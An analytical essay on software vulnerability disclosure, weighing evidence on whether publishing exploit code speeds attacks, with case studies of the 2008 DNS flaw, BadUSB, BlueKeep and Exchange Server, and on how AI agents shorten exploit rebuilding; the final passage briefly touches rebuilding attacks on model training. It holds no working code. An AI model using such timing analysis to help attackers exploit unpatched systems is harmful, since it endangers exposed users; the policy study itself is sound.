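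Both organisations in effect argue that secrecy now protects customers less. In the simplified model, if the harm from a secret flaw rises from 1 unit per day to 4, the best date for a patch moves from day 60 to day 30. But this vendor would miss a 30-day deadline, because even after publication it would not finish the patch until day 40. The best deadline would then be day 40, unless AI also made patches cheaper to produce.

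Vendors raised much the same problem with Project Zero. They warned that some companies might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet, and that others would neglect more severe flaws to meet it. One reason Silvanovich gives for shortening the deadline gradually is the risk of exposing users while vendors are still improving. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help.

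Open-source projects may be slow to fix flaws because they lack people rather than motivation. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that an Anthropic programme had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 such projects by July 2026, and describes maintainers as overwhelmed. Anthropic says it supplies a patch or a temporary protection where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. It also admits that some serious flaws had passed its old 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Delaying publication avoids exposing users for now, but a deadline puts less pressure on a vendor that has seen other deadlines pass without consequences.

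Vendors are changing what they publish, too. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, may give less detail about lower-risk flaws that it finds itself, so that customers focus on the dangerous ones. It also plans to release combined updates twice a month for flaws that it finds in large numbers with AI.

### Whether the pressure depends on code

Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publishing information about a flaw. They did not separate descriptions from working exploits, so their estimate can't show how much more slowly a vendor would fix a flaw if researchers withheld the exploit code.

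Project Zero's results are more relevant to the question, because the team does release proof-of-concept code, though it says that almost none of this code is ready for use in an attack. A typical report covers one flaw in a chain of several, and an attacker would have to find the others and make the whole chain reliable. Most vendors still met the deadline, which suggests that they respond to the prospect of publication even when researchers are not threatening to release a complete attack.

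The simplified model gives a reason to expect this. Suppose adding working code raises the harm after publication from 9 units per day to 16. With a 60-day deadline, the vendor patches on day 60 with or without the code. The code speeds up the patch only when the vendor would otherwise miss the deadline. With a 20-day deadline, it brings the patch forward from day 40 to day 30. Customers lose 180 units instead of 200, despite the greater daily harm after publication, but the faster patch costs the vendor 30 units more.

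A researcher can therefore withhold the code from the public and keep most of the pressure on the vendor by setting a firm date and publishing a description of the flaw on that date. The researcher can still share the code privately so the vendor can confirm the flaw and test its patch. But giving a vendor working code in private does not always settle disagreements about the flaw. Childs describes how Valentina Palmiotti of IBM gave Microsoft a working exploit at a hacking contest, and Microsoft then published a severity rating that Childs found odd.

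The case for public code is strongest when a vendor denies that a flaw is serious or refuses to fix it. Project Zero publishes the technical details in such cases, and says that vendors have since assessed its reports much more carefully. A working exploit might persuade these vendors faster than a description would, because customers could see the attack succeed. Neither Project Zero nor Arora and colleagues compared similar flaws published with and without code, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

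## Does public exploit code lead to more or earlier attacks?

Publishing exploit code may put extra pressure on vendors, but attackers can also use it. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to measure how many more attacks follow a disclosure and how much sooner they come.

### Attacks on decoy computers

Victims overlook many attacks and report only some of those they notice. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, avoided this problem by using records from 14 honeypots. These are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic that reaches them is suspicious. The records covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 software flaws at random from a public catalogue and counted the attempts to exploit each one.

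In one honeypot study, publishing an unpatched flaw added an estimated 0.74 attacks per honeypot per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, added 0.25, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Attackers also seemed to learn from patches. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when the vendor released a patch at the same time, and 40 days after publication when it did not.

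These results rest on few cases and change with the method. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. In one regression, a patch for a public flaw was associated with 0.17 more attacks per day. With controls for the time since publication and since the patch, it was associated with about 31 fewer attacks per day. That estimate is hard to take literally, because the average unpatched public flaw drew only 0.45 attacks per day.

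The analysis also included a variable for whether an exploit was available, which had no significant effect. This is very weak evidence that public exploit code is harmless, because the researchers counted a written explanation of how to exploit a flaw as an exploit, even without code. Their model also had a separate term for almost every flaw that attracted attacks, which left almost no variation in attacks for the exploit variable to explain.

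Their economic model is more useful here, because it shows how code could matter. An attacker who doesn't yet have an exploit will get one only if

cost of the exploit < k × (v × s × (1 − p) − c)

The attacker can launch k attacks, each costing c, and gains v from each success. The share of computers with the flaw is s, and p is the share of those whose owners have installed the patch.

Suppose an attacker can launch 1,000 attacks at $0.50 each, a success is worth $20, and 10 per cent of computers have the flaw. Before anyone has patched, an exploit is worth up to $1,500 after launch costs. An attacker who could write one for $600 would do so until 45 per cent of the affected computers had the patch, while one who would need to spend $5,000 would never attack. If the code is public and free, it is worthwhile for both to start attacking until 75 per cent have patched. In this model, public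 code brings in less skilled attackers and keeps an old flaw worth attacking for longer.

### Full disclosure and limited disclosure

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way, typically to the vendor first. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The effect was larger when people reported many flaws at once. The researchers suggest that attackers may deliberately focus on times when security staff are busy.

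Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws given limited disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article in the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog. The total number of attacks was about the same for both groups, but attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. They take this pattern as a sign that full disclosure also made defenders act faster, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

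The alerts count attempts, so equal numbers of attacks can cause different amounts of harm. Suppose 80 per cent of systems are unpatched in the first month but only 40 per cent in the third. Of 100 attempts, 80 would reach an unpatched system if made in the first month, compared with 40 if made in the third. Full disclosure would have to speed up patching a great deal to offset that difference.

Related studies differ on the volume of attacks. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier paper on 960 clients of a US security provider, reports a slight decrease in volume under immediate disclosure. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey studied schemes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, such as the Zero Day Initiative. Flaws disclosed through these schemes attracted fewer attempts, and attacks on them spread less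 widely. The findings are more consistent on speed and spread than on volume. However, the studies compare ways of disclosing a flaw, and full disclosure may include working code or only a detailed description, so the results do not isolate the effect of code.

### The Kenna and Cyentia studies

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a data science firm, studied exploit code directly. Kenna commissioned the research and supplied much of the data, and Cyentia did the analysis. Kenna had a commercial interest in the subject. It sold vulnerability management, which helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, and one recommendation from the research is that organisations should track newly published exploits and set their priorities accordingly.

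For Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020), Cyentia found signs of real attacks on 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws catalogued in 2019. It then tracked the share of vulnerable systems that organisations had fixed and the share of organisations that had detected attacks, out of all that ever did. Attacks spread faster than fixes, giving attackers the advantage, for about nine of the 15 months studied. For flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch, attackers had the advantage for 12 months.

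Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) measured this as the area under the repair curve minus the area under the attack curve, so a positive number means defenders have the advantage. The new analysis covered flaws published since 2017 and measured time from publication instead of from the patch. On average, defenders were now ahead for the whole two years.

An overall verdict that changes so easily should not carry much weight. The two curves also measure different things. The attack curve reaches 100 per cent whether the attacks eventually hit two organisations or 20,000, so attackers can count as "ahead" on a flaw that hardly anyone exploits.

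### Why 47 days became 98

The most quoted result is that attacks come earlier when someone publishes exploit code before the patch rather than after it. In the 2020 analysis, they came an average of 47 days earlier. In the 2021 analysis, the difference was 98 days, with a median of 90. The 98-day figure compares the timing of attacks on two groups of flaws and does not involve defenders, so Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* wrongly described it as a period in which attackers hit more systems than defenders could protect.

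The number doubled mainly because Cyentia followed the flaws for longer. The gap between the two attack curves widens over time, so a longer study gives a larger average. In a hypothetical example, attacks on flaws with early code reach 20 per cent of their eventual spread 10 days sooner than attacks on other flaws, 40 per cent 50 days sooner, and 60 per cent 150 days sooner. A study that stopped at the 40 per cent mark would average 10 and 50 to get 30 days, while one that continued to 60 per cent would average all three to get 70. Cyentia advises readers not to focus too much on the exact figure.

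Late patches could also produce part of the gap, because Cyentia counted days from the patch. Suppose attacks on two flaws both begin 30 days after publication. One vendor releases its patch on the day of publication, so the attacks start 30 days after the patch. The other vendor takes 60 days, so the attacks start 30 days before it. The second flaw appears to have been attacked 60 days earlier, although the attackers behaved the same way. Flaws patched late are also more likely to fall in the group where code came first. But late patches do not easily explain why the gap keeps widening, since a late patch would move the whole curve by the same amount.

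Both groups in this comparison had public code, so the 98 days are evidence about when to publish code but don't show what happens when nobody does.

### Whether early code hastened repair

Cyentia found no sign that a public exploit makes organisations act, as supporters of early publication argue it does. The last three rows of this table show some of the underlying figures, taken from SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

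| Measure | Code before patch | Patch before code |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix, over the first year | 63 days | 53 days |
| Time to fix half of the vulnerable systems | 112 days | 97 days |
| Systems fixed after 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems fixed after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median time until a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

The differences in repair are small, and the wait for a patch could account for them, because time was measured from when the flaw entered the public catalogue, even if no patch existed yet. The figures also describe how organisations install patches, so they don't contradict the evidence that disclosure makes vendors write patches sooner.

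The last row concerns detection signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack. Cyentia asked whether early code led to earlier attacks or only helped defenders see attacks that were already under way. If attacks had been going unseen, detections should rise sharply on the day a signature comes out. For 17 per cent of flaws, the first detection came on that day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of all recorded attack activity. Better detection may therefore explain some early first sightings, but it explains little of the later spread of attacks.

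### Whether code causes the attacks

In the 2021 data, 6.5 per cent of almost 60,000 flaws had public code, 3.7 per cent had recorded attacks, and 1.3 per cent had both. Attackers therefore exploited about 20 per cent of the flaws with public code and less than 3 per cent of the rest. Among exploited flaws, those with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much activity as the others, across six times as many organisations.

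These differences are large, but a serious flaw in a popular product attracts both researchers who write exploits and criminals who would have attacked anyway. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports that about 44 per cent of code injection flaws had a public proof of concept, against 10 per cent of flaws that let a program read memory it shouldn't. The types of flaw with the most public code tend to be easy to exploit and to have severe consequences.

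A flaw's severity also matters when attackers already have code. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined flaws whose exploits criminals were selling on an underground market. Real attacks followed for 93 per cent of the critical flaws and 62 per cent of the others. Exploits were on sale for both groups, so the existence of code cannot explain the gap.

Public exploit code helps predict attacks, but it may not cause them. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) cites an earlier finding that the existence of a proof of concept is a much stronger sign of risk than the standard severity score. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public code as a measure of supply and attacks as a measure of use, and calls the link between them loose. Much of the public code is never used in attacks,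 and many attacks rely on unpublished code. In the Kenna data, about two-thirds of exploited flaws had no known public code, although some kinds of attack don't need any.

Among the exploited flaws in the 2020 analysis, attackers had struck 21 per cent before exploit code was public and 56 per cent by a month after its release. The rise is consistent with code encouraging attacks, but patches and technical descriptions usually appear in the same few weeks and may also explain it.

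Cyentia compared only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a victim's computer remotely, which are among the most dangerous. Those with public code still attracted nearly 30 times as much activity as those without, so the type of flaw alone doesn't explain the difference. Cyentia also found that attacks spread at much the same pace whatever a flaw's severity score. This makes severity a less likely explanation for the shift in timing, though severity could still help explain the 15-fold difference in volume.

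Neither check adjusts for how widely organisations use a product, how easy the flaw is to exploit, or whether the vendor had cooperated with the finder. Cyentia wrote in 2020 that it still had to account for confounding factors. A year later it said it had ruled out all other hypotheses, but it had tested only faster repair and faster detection. The data make it likely that public code adds to attacks, because using it takes less skill than writing an exploit and hacking tools often incorporate it. The data don't support a claim that public code multiplies attacks by 15.

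### Attacks that begin before the patch

If attackers usually strike before a patch exists, they may not need researchers' code. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes the best known figures on this timing. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that Mandiant's mean time from patch to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and that Mandiant estimates −7 days for 2025. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concludes that attacks now routinely begin before the patch.

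The average covers only exploited flaws, not the far larger number that attackers ignore. It also depends heavily on the mix of flaws. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before the vendor had a patch, and that the mean for that year was five days. In the 2020 Kenna analysis, by contrast, attacks preceded the patch for only about 11 per cent of exploited flaws. Besides covering different years, the two draw on different sources. Mandiant investigates serious intrusions, while Kenna relied largely on automatic sensors that also pick up crude attempts.

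A negative average shows that some attackers did not need public code, but it does not show that the code did no harm. Suppose attackers exploit seven of ten flaws 16 days before the patch, and use code published by researchers to exploit the other three 14 days after it. The average is −7 days. If the researchers had withheld the code and those three attacks had come 60 days after the patch, the average would have been about +7. The code brought three attacks forward by 46 days each, but someone who saw only the −7 might think it made no difference.

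The first attack on a flaw can also be a small part of the total. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites work by Bilge and Dumitras, who found 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of up to 100,000. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Mandiant's average counts only the earliest attack on each flaw, so the three later groups do not affect it.

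Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted the days from the publication of a serious flaw to its entry in a catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. This interval could shrink because attackers exploit flaws sooner or because CISA lists them sooner. *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) reports data from the company VulnCheck on 159 flaws already known to be exploited. Attackers exploited 28.3 per cent of these, or about 45, within a day of disclosure. This figure is widely attributed to Mandiant and repeated as a share of all flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure* (2025) gives VulnCheck's figures for longer periods.

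| Company | Interval measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first known attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, about −7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication to entry in CISA's catalogue | Median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days, mean from 61.0 to 28.5 |
| VulnCheck | Publication to first known attack | Within a day or earlier for 23.6% of exploited flaws in 2024 and 32.1% in early 2025 |

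All three series point to faster attacks, but none records whether the attackers used public code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found that public code for serious flaws in CISA's catalogue appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. Rapid7 found that flaws entered the same catalogue a median of five days after disclosure. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that many attackers do not wait for researchers to publish code.

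### The Exchange Server case

The 2021 attacks on Microsoft's email software, Exchange Server, show how hard it is to isolate the effect of public exploit code even when the dates are known. They appear in *Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?* (Help Net Security, 2021), an opinion piece from the security company Radware that opposes publishing working exploits.

Another security company, Volexity, had identified the attack in early January. Microsoft released a patch on 2 March. On 9 March, when perhaps half of the vulnerable servers were still unpatched, a researcher posted a proof of concept on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, and Microsoft took it down. Criminals began using the flaw to spread DearCry ransomware on the same day, and two more criminal campaigns followed on 12 and 19 March. By the end of the month, ten advanced hacking groups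 had exploited Exchange servers. Four of those groups emerged after the code was published.

Those four groups are the strongest evidence against publication, but they may not have needed the code. They could have worked out the flaw from the patch, which had been available for a week, or obtained an exploit from one of the six groups that already had one. The DearCry attackers struck so quickly that they had probably prepared beforehand. To settle the question, investigators would have to check whether the groups' tools copied the posted code. The article doesn't report such a check.

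Another case from the same month shows how quickly other people could develop an exploit from a patch. On 10 March the network equipment company F5 announced a patch for a serious flaw and withheld the details to give its customers time to install it. Several researchers worked out the flaw from the patch and published exploits by 15 March. Within three days, attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable F5 devices on a large scale.

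Dozens of other versions of the Exchange exploit later appeared on GitHub, so the researcher's decision to publish the first may have mattered less than the existence of public code in general. If another version would have come out a few days later anyway, withholding the first would have gained defenders only that much time. With tens of thousands of servers still exposed, even a few days could have prevented some break-ins, but nobody can say how many.

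### Code before, soon after and long after a patch

Publishing a working attack before a patch exists probably leads to earlier attacks. The Kenna analyses and the work of Mitra and Ransbotham both support this with different data, but they differ on whether defenders also act sooner. Cyentia measured repair times and found no improvement, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham inferred faster countermeasures from the fact that attacks ended earlier. It is uncertain how much earlier attacks begin, because the 98-day figure also reflects late patches and differences between the flaws. The case for publishing is better when many attackers already have an exploit, because the code then equips fewer new attackers. Even then, Radware argues, defenders mostly need to know what traces an attack leaves, which researchers can publish without a working exploit.

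Many systems are still open to attack in the first weeks after a patch. In the 2020 analysis, organisations took about a month to fix half of their vulnerable systems and about five months to fix 80 per cent. Skilled attackers can use the patch to build their own exploit, increasingly with the help of AI agents, so public code mostly helps people who could not build one themselves. Holding it back for a few weeks probably reduces harm, and Cyentia recommended a longer gap between patch and exploit for this reason. The evidence for this period is weaker than for code released before a patch, because no study compares similar flaws with and without public code.

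Such a delay does deprive defenders of code they could use to write detection rules. In 33 cases that *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* examined, exploit code was public a median of 22 days before anyone published a rule for detecting the attack. The researchers built a tool that turns exploit code into detection rules, which could shorten that gap. Giving the code privately to the people who write the rules would provide much of the same benefit.

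Code published long after a patch seems to carry much less risk, though none of these studies measured it directly. About 90 per cent of the exploited flaws in the 2020 analysis were attacked within six months of the patch. The true share is somewhat lower, because the study ended in mid-2020 and missed later attacks. Late code will seldom prompt the first attacks on a flaw, and most organisations have usually installed the patch by then. However, they patch some products much more slowly than others. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. Researchers who want to publish old exploits for slowly patched products should check how many systems are still exposed, because the age of the patch is a poor guide.

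## How long a withheld attack stays out of others' hands

Holding code back for a few weeks helps only if nobody else publishes a working version in the meantime. Researchers can only guess how long others will take, but they can base the guess on dates from three well-known software flaws. In each case, the people who first had a working attack kept it private, and somebody else later published one.

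### The DNS flaw of 2008

The domain name system (DNS) converts a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make DNS servers store false addresses, so that someone who typed in a bank's name could be sent to a thief's copy of the site. The flaw was in the design of DNS, and many vendors' products shared it. CERT (2008) reports that its first contact about the flaw was on 19 March and that it contacted roughly 150 vendors.

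The vendors released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky withheld both the description and the code, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days. He planned to explain everything on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), the vendors had chosen a patch that would mask the nature of the flaw, because attackers often work backwards from a patch.

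The details stayed secret for 13 days. Some researchers doubted that the flaw was serious, since Kaminsky had given few details and had a conference talk to promote. He briefed two doubters by telephone, including Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security, and convinced both. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher, read some introductory material and posted a guess about the flaw on his blog. In a mailing-list message that day, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, natron (2008) called the guess close but incomplete. Matasano then published the missing details on its blog, possibly by accident, and took the post down too late to keep them secret.

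JVN's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), a timeline from Japan's vulnerability database, lists public exploit code on 23 July, two days after the leak. It also lists a few reports of attacks on 25 July and a confirmed attack on 29 July, which sent some AT&T customers in Texas to a fake Google page loaded with advertisements. HD Moore, who had helped write the published code, worked for a company that relied on the affected server. He describes the attack in Rapid7's *DNS Attacks in the Wild* (2008) as a five-minute annoyance in which nobody stole data, but doesn't say whether the attackers used his code.

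Many defenders patched their servers during the 13 days. Kaminsky's website had a tool that tested whether a visitor's DNS server was vulnerable. *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* (Prince, 2008) reports that the share of vulnerable results fell from 86 per cent in the first days after the patch to 52 per cent by 24 July. The leak probably caused some of that fall, and people who test their servers are more likely than most to patch them. CircleID reports that by 6 August, patches protected 120 million broadband users, or 42 per cent of subscribers. Between 30 and 40 per cent of DNS servers were still vulnerable.

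Secrecy also meant that administrators had to decide whether to install a patch that disrupted some firewalls without knowing what the flaw was, and many complained that they couldn't weigh the risk. In *Lesson From the DNS Bug*, Schneier thought the secret was bound to get out because so many people knew it and others were clever enough to guess it. He was surprised that it had lasted so long.

The delay came from hiding the description. Once a full explanation was public, skilled people published working code in about two days, so withholding only the code would have given defenders very little extra time.

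### BadUSB

In August 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed at Black Hat that an attacker could reprogram the built-in software of ordinary USB devices. A memory stick could, for example, act as a keyboard and type commands into the computer. They called the attack BadUSB and did not release their code. Nohl told the BBC that they wanted to give manufacturers time to respond (*Attack code for 'unpatchable' USB flaw released*). SC Magazine adds that no patch could easily fix the devices.

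Less than two months later, on 26 September, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson published code of their own. In *On The Ethics of BadUSB*, Caudill (2014) says that manufacturers had quickly dismissed the threat and that defenders had no way to test for it. Withholding the attack had therefore helped provoke the release. Wilson also argued that criminal groups could afford to repeat Nohl and Lell's work, so secrecy disadvantaged only defenders.

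Wilson told the conference audience that he and Caudill were holding nothing back, but their release covered only one model of controller chip. A week later, Caudill wrote that they could probably build a version that spread between computers through memory sticks, but that they would not release one. He thought anyone skilled enough to turn the published code into something that dangerous could have built it without that code.

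Nohl doubted that the release would put useful pressure on anyone. The USB standard itself makes the attack possible, he said, and no single vendor can change it. Caudill thought manufacturers could at least make their devices reject unauthorised software, but he expected this to take years to help because so many older devices were in use.

The best-known attacks came more than five years later. In March 2020 someone mailed a company a USB device disguised as part of a gift-card offer, which TechCentral.ie's *Cybercriminal group mails malicious USB dongles to targeted companies* (2020) called the first known use of BadUSB by criminals. Earlier cases may have gone unpublicised. The FBI's *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022) reports that the criminal group FIN7 was still mailing such devices to American defence companies in November 2021.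 The group used devices that anyone could buy, and similar ones were already on sale when Caudill and Wilson published. Nothing in these accounts connects the devices to the 2014 code.

Trustwave, the security company that examined the 2020 device, says such attacks are uncommon. An attacker has to get a physical object into each victim's hands, and published code doesn't make that easier. If Caudill and Wilson had also withheld their code, the known attacks would probably have happened anyway.

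### BlueKeep

BlueKeep was a flaw in the remote desktop feature of older versions of Windows. An attacker could use it to take over a computer across the internet without a password, and a malicious program could use it to spread between machines. Microsoft released a patch on 14 May 2019 and, unusually, included versions of Windows it no longer supported.

Expert teams soon had private exploits for BlueKeep. SearchSecurity's *'BlueKeep' Windows Remote Desktop flaw gets PoC exploits* (2019) reports that McAfee and Zerodium could crash an unpatched computer by 19 May. Two days later, McAfee announced that it could run any program it chose on such a computer. Zerodium and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had similar exploits within days, and none of the three released its code. McAfee's *RDP Stands for "Really DO Patch!"* says that publication would be irresponsible and might help criminals. It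 also says that criminals extremely likely had an exploit already, but five months passed before an attack came to light.

On 23 July 2019, the company Immunity began selling a BlueKeep exploit as part of a toolkit for security testers. In SearchSecurity's *Immunity selling new BlueKeep exploit, defends decision* (2019), Immunity's chief executive said the exploit had taken about two months to develop and argued that customers needed a real attack to test whether their defences worked. The sale resembled gated access but did little to restrict who could get the exploit. A spokesperson said there were no limits on who could buy it, and an outside expert thought a well-resourced customer could easily extract the exploit from the toolkit and use it elsewhere.

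The first free exploit module came on 6 September from Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks that the company Rapid7 develops with volunteers. According to Rapid7's *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019), Metasploit's developers had received working code from a contributor "earlier this summer" and had been testing and extending it since. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) gives two reasons for the release. Defenders who depend on free tools need access to the same attacks as criminals, and more developers could help make the exploit reliable. At that point the user had to enter details of the target by hand, and a mistake would crash the target.

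Honeypots began crashing on 23 October. Microsoft (2019) investigated with two outside researchers and traced the crashes to the Metasploit module, which attackers were using to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Microsoft also found that a September mining campaign that did not use BlueKeep had contacted the same control server, so the same group was probably behind both. That group was already breaking into computers and added BlueKeep to its methods only after a free exploit appeared. This is much better evidence that published code equipped attackers than anything from the Exchange Server case. Kopriva (2019), in *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact*, allows that the attackers may have used a similar exploit instead.

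Defenders used the module before attackers did. Microsoft could detect it in early September, several weeks before the honeypots crashed.

The four months without free code protected some people by giving them time to patch. Dahlberg (2019), in *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems*, counted 972,829 vulnerable computers exposed to the internet on 31 May and 788,214 on 23 July. Owners were fixing about 5,200 a day in June but only about 830 a day by July. At the July rate, they would have fixed about 37,000 more before Metasploit published its exploit, or about 5 per cent of those remaining. According to Kopriva, news of real attacks in November did not visibly speed up patching. By late summer, withholding helped mainly by keeping an easy exploit away from criminals while about three-quarters of a million computers stayed vulnerable.

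### Why the delays differed

| Flaw | Details became available | Free working code | Delay | First known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 21 July 2008, by a leak | 23 July 2008 | 2 days | Late July 2008 |
| BadUSB | August 2014, in a talk | 26 September 2014 | Under 2 months | March 2020, with purchased devices |
| BlueKeep | 14 May 2019, through the patch | 6 September 2019 | 115 days | October 2019 |

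Technical difficulty explains only part of the difference. McAfee had a working BlueKeep exploit after seven days. Free exploit code took another 108 days to appear, mostly because the people who could write it chose not to publish or wanted to improve it first. After the DNS leak, people who wanted to publish started writing exploits immediately.

How long an attack stays private therefore depends heavily on how many people have a working version, even if nearly all of them are discreet. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of publishing it in any given week. If five people have one, the expected wait before publication is about 20 weeks, and the chance of the attack staying private for 16 weeks, roughly as long as BlueKeep did, is 45 per cent. If 50 people have one, the expected wait is two and a half weeks, and the chance of lasting 16 weeks is about 1 in 3,000.

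Three cases can't establish a typical delay. They are well known partly because somebody published code, and a flaw with no public code would attract less attention. Withholding may therefore last longer on average than it did in these cases. But the dates show only when code became public, and criminals or intelligence agencies could have had private versions earlier.

### How exploit developers decide what to publish

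The delay depends heavily on who is willing to publish, so it helps to know how people decide whether to do so. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits. The interviewees included independent researchers, security staff at software companies, and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission.

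The developers did not agree on what counts as a proof of concept. The least demanding definition was code that only crashes a program. One developer accepted nothing less than automated code that anyone could run with the same result, and another's ideal was a tool that takes over a computer as soon as the user types in that computer's address. A promise to "withhold the proof of concept" can therefore mean very different things. Publishing a crash demonstration still leaves an attacker with work to do, although in the BlueKeep case an expert team needed only about two more days to get from a crash to full control.

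Several of the developers delay publication rather than refuse it. One waits until users have had a few months to install the patch. Another keeps fully weaponised code private for a year or two. A third rarely shows his code even to vendors, because other researchers told him that their code had appeared online a few days after they submitted it. One developer had helped build a complete exploit that leaked to attackers, who used it against several organisations.

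Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that a vendor's responsiveness affects disclosure decisions more than anything else. One developer reported a flaw to Microsoft, felt that the company ignored him, and put his code on the web. Microsoft released a patch three days later. He believed that publishing the code had prompted the patch, though Microsoft may have had it almost ready. A maker of smart lights told another developer that it wasn't interested in his report.

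The developer with the smart lights avoids setting deadlines because he thinks threats get lawyers involved. Project Zero's experience with fixed deadlines may not apply to people like him, who work without a large company's backing.

A capable person may need little information to build a working attack. In one story from the interviews, a developer told an anonymous online group about a limited flaw he had found in a Microsoft website. Another member worked out how to extend it, took the servers down for two or three minutes, and then refused to share the code.

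The study shows what kinds of reasoning exist, but a sample of 16 people is too small to show how common each kind is. All of them were men, and most came through professional networks, which favours people who like to talk about their work. Anyone who supplies criminals has good reason not to volunteer, though one participant admitted to having sold exploits in the past. He also told the stories about the three-day patch and the server outage, so some of the most striking evidence comes from one man. The researchers checked many of the accounts against public records or live demonstrations, but they couldn't check motives. They had found 95 per cent of their themes by the twelfth interview, which suggests that a few more interviews with similar people would have added little. People they could not reach might still have raised other themes.

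### What AI does to the rebuild time

AI agents can now do much of the programming needed to rebuild an attack, and Landolt and colleagues put the time from patch to working exploit at hours. One developer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues lets AI write a starting point, and another likes Python partly because AI agents handle it well. Al Alsadi and colleagues think AI also makes developers more confident and ambitious, so they take on harder targets and produce more complete weapons, but the study didn't measure how much time AI saves.

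The three older cases suggest that AI will weaken withholding most where withholding used to work best. After the DNS leak, people published code in two days without AI, so a faster rebuild would have given attackers at most two extra days. With BadUSB, code was not the obstacle. AI would have changed the BlueKeep case most. Expert teams had the attack after a week, while the group that eventually used it had to wait nearly four months for a free copy. If an AI agent had let that group rebuild the attack as McAfee did, withholding would have lost nearly all of its benefit.

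AI also increases the number of people who could publish their own version of the attack. In the invented example above, increasing the number of capable people from five to 50 cut the expected wait from 20 weeks to two and a half, even though each person was just as discreet as before.

Some security professionals conclude that researchers should publish their exploits. Douglas McKee of Rapid7 argues this in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He says that sophisticated attackers will write their own exploits regardless, and that defenders can now give published code to an AI model and get detection rules within seconds. He offers no measurements, and Rapid7 develops Metasploit, so it has an interest in exploits being published freely.

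But McKee's own opening example shows how quickly attackers can use published code. In December 2025 attackers used public exploit code for a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used published code 22 minutes after its release. The group that used the BlueKeep module had taken about seven weeks. AI may have made withheld code easier to rebuild, but attackers also use published code much sooner than they once did. A delay of a few days can therefore still matter if defenders are about to finish a repair.

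### Obstacles to rebuilding a training attack

Someone rebuilding a training attack usually works from a paper rather than a software patch, and papers often leave out small decisions that made the experiment work. An AI agent can try many possibilities, but it has to check which ones work. It can check an ordinary exploit in seconds, but to check a training attack it has to train a model and test it.

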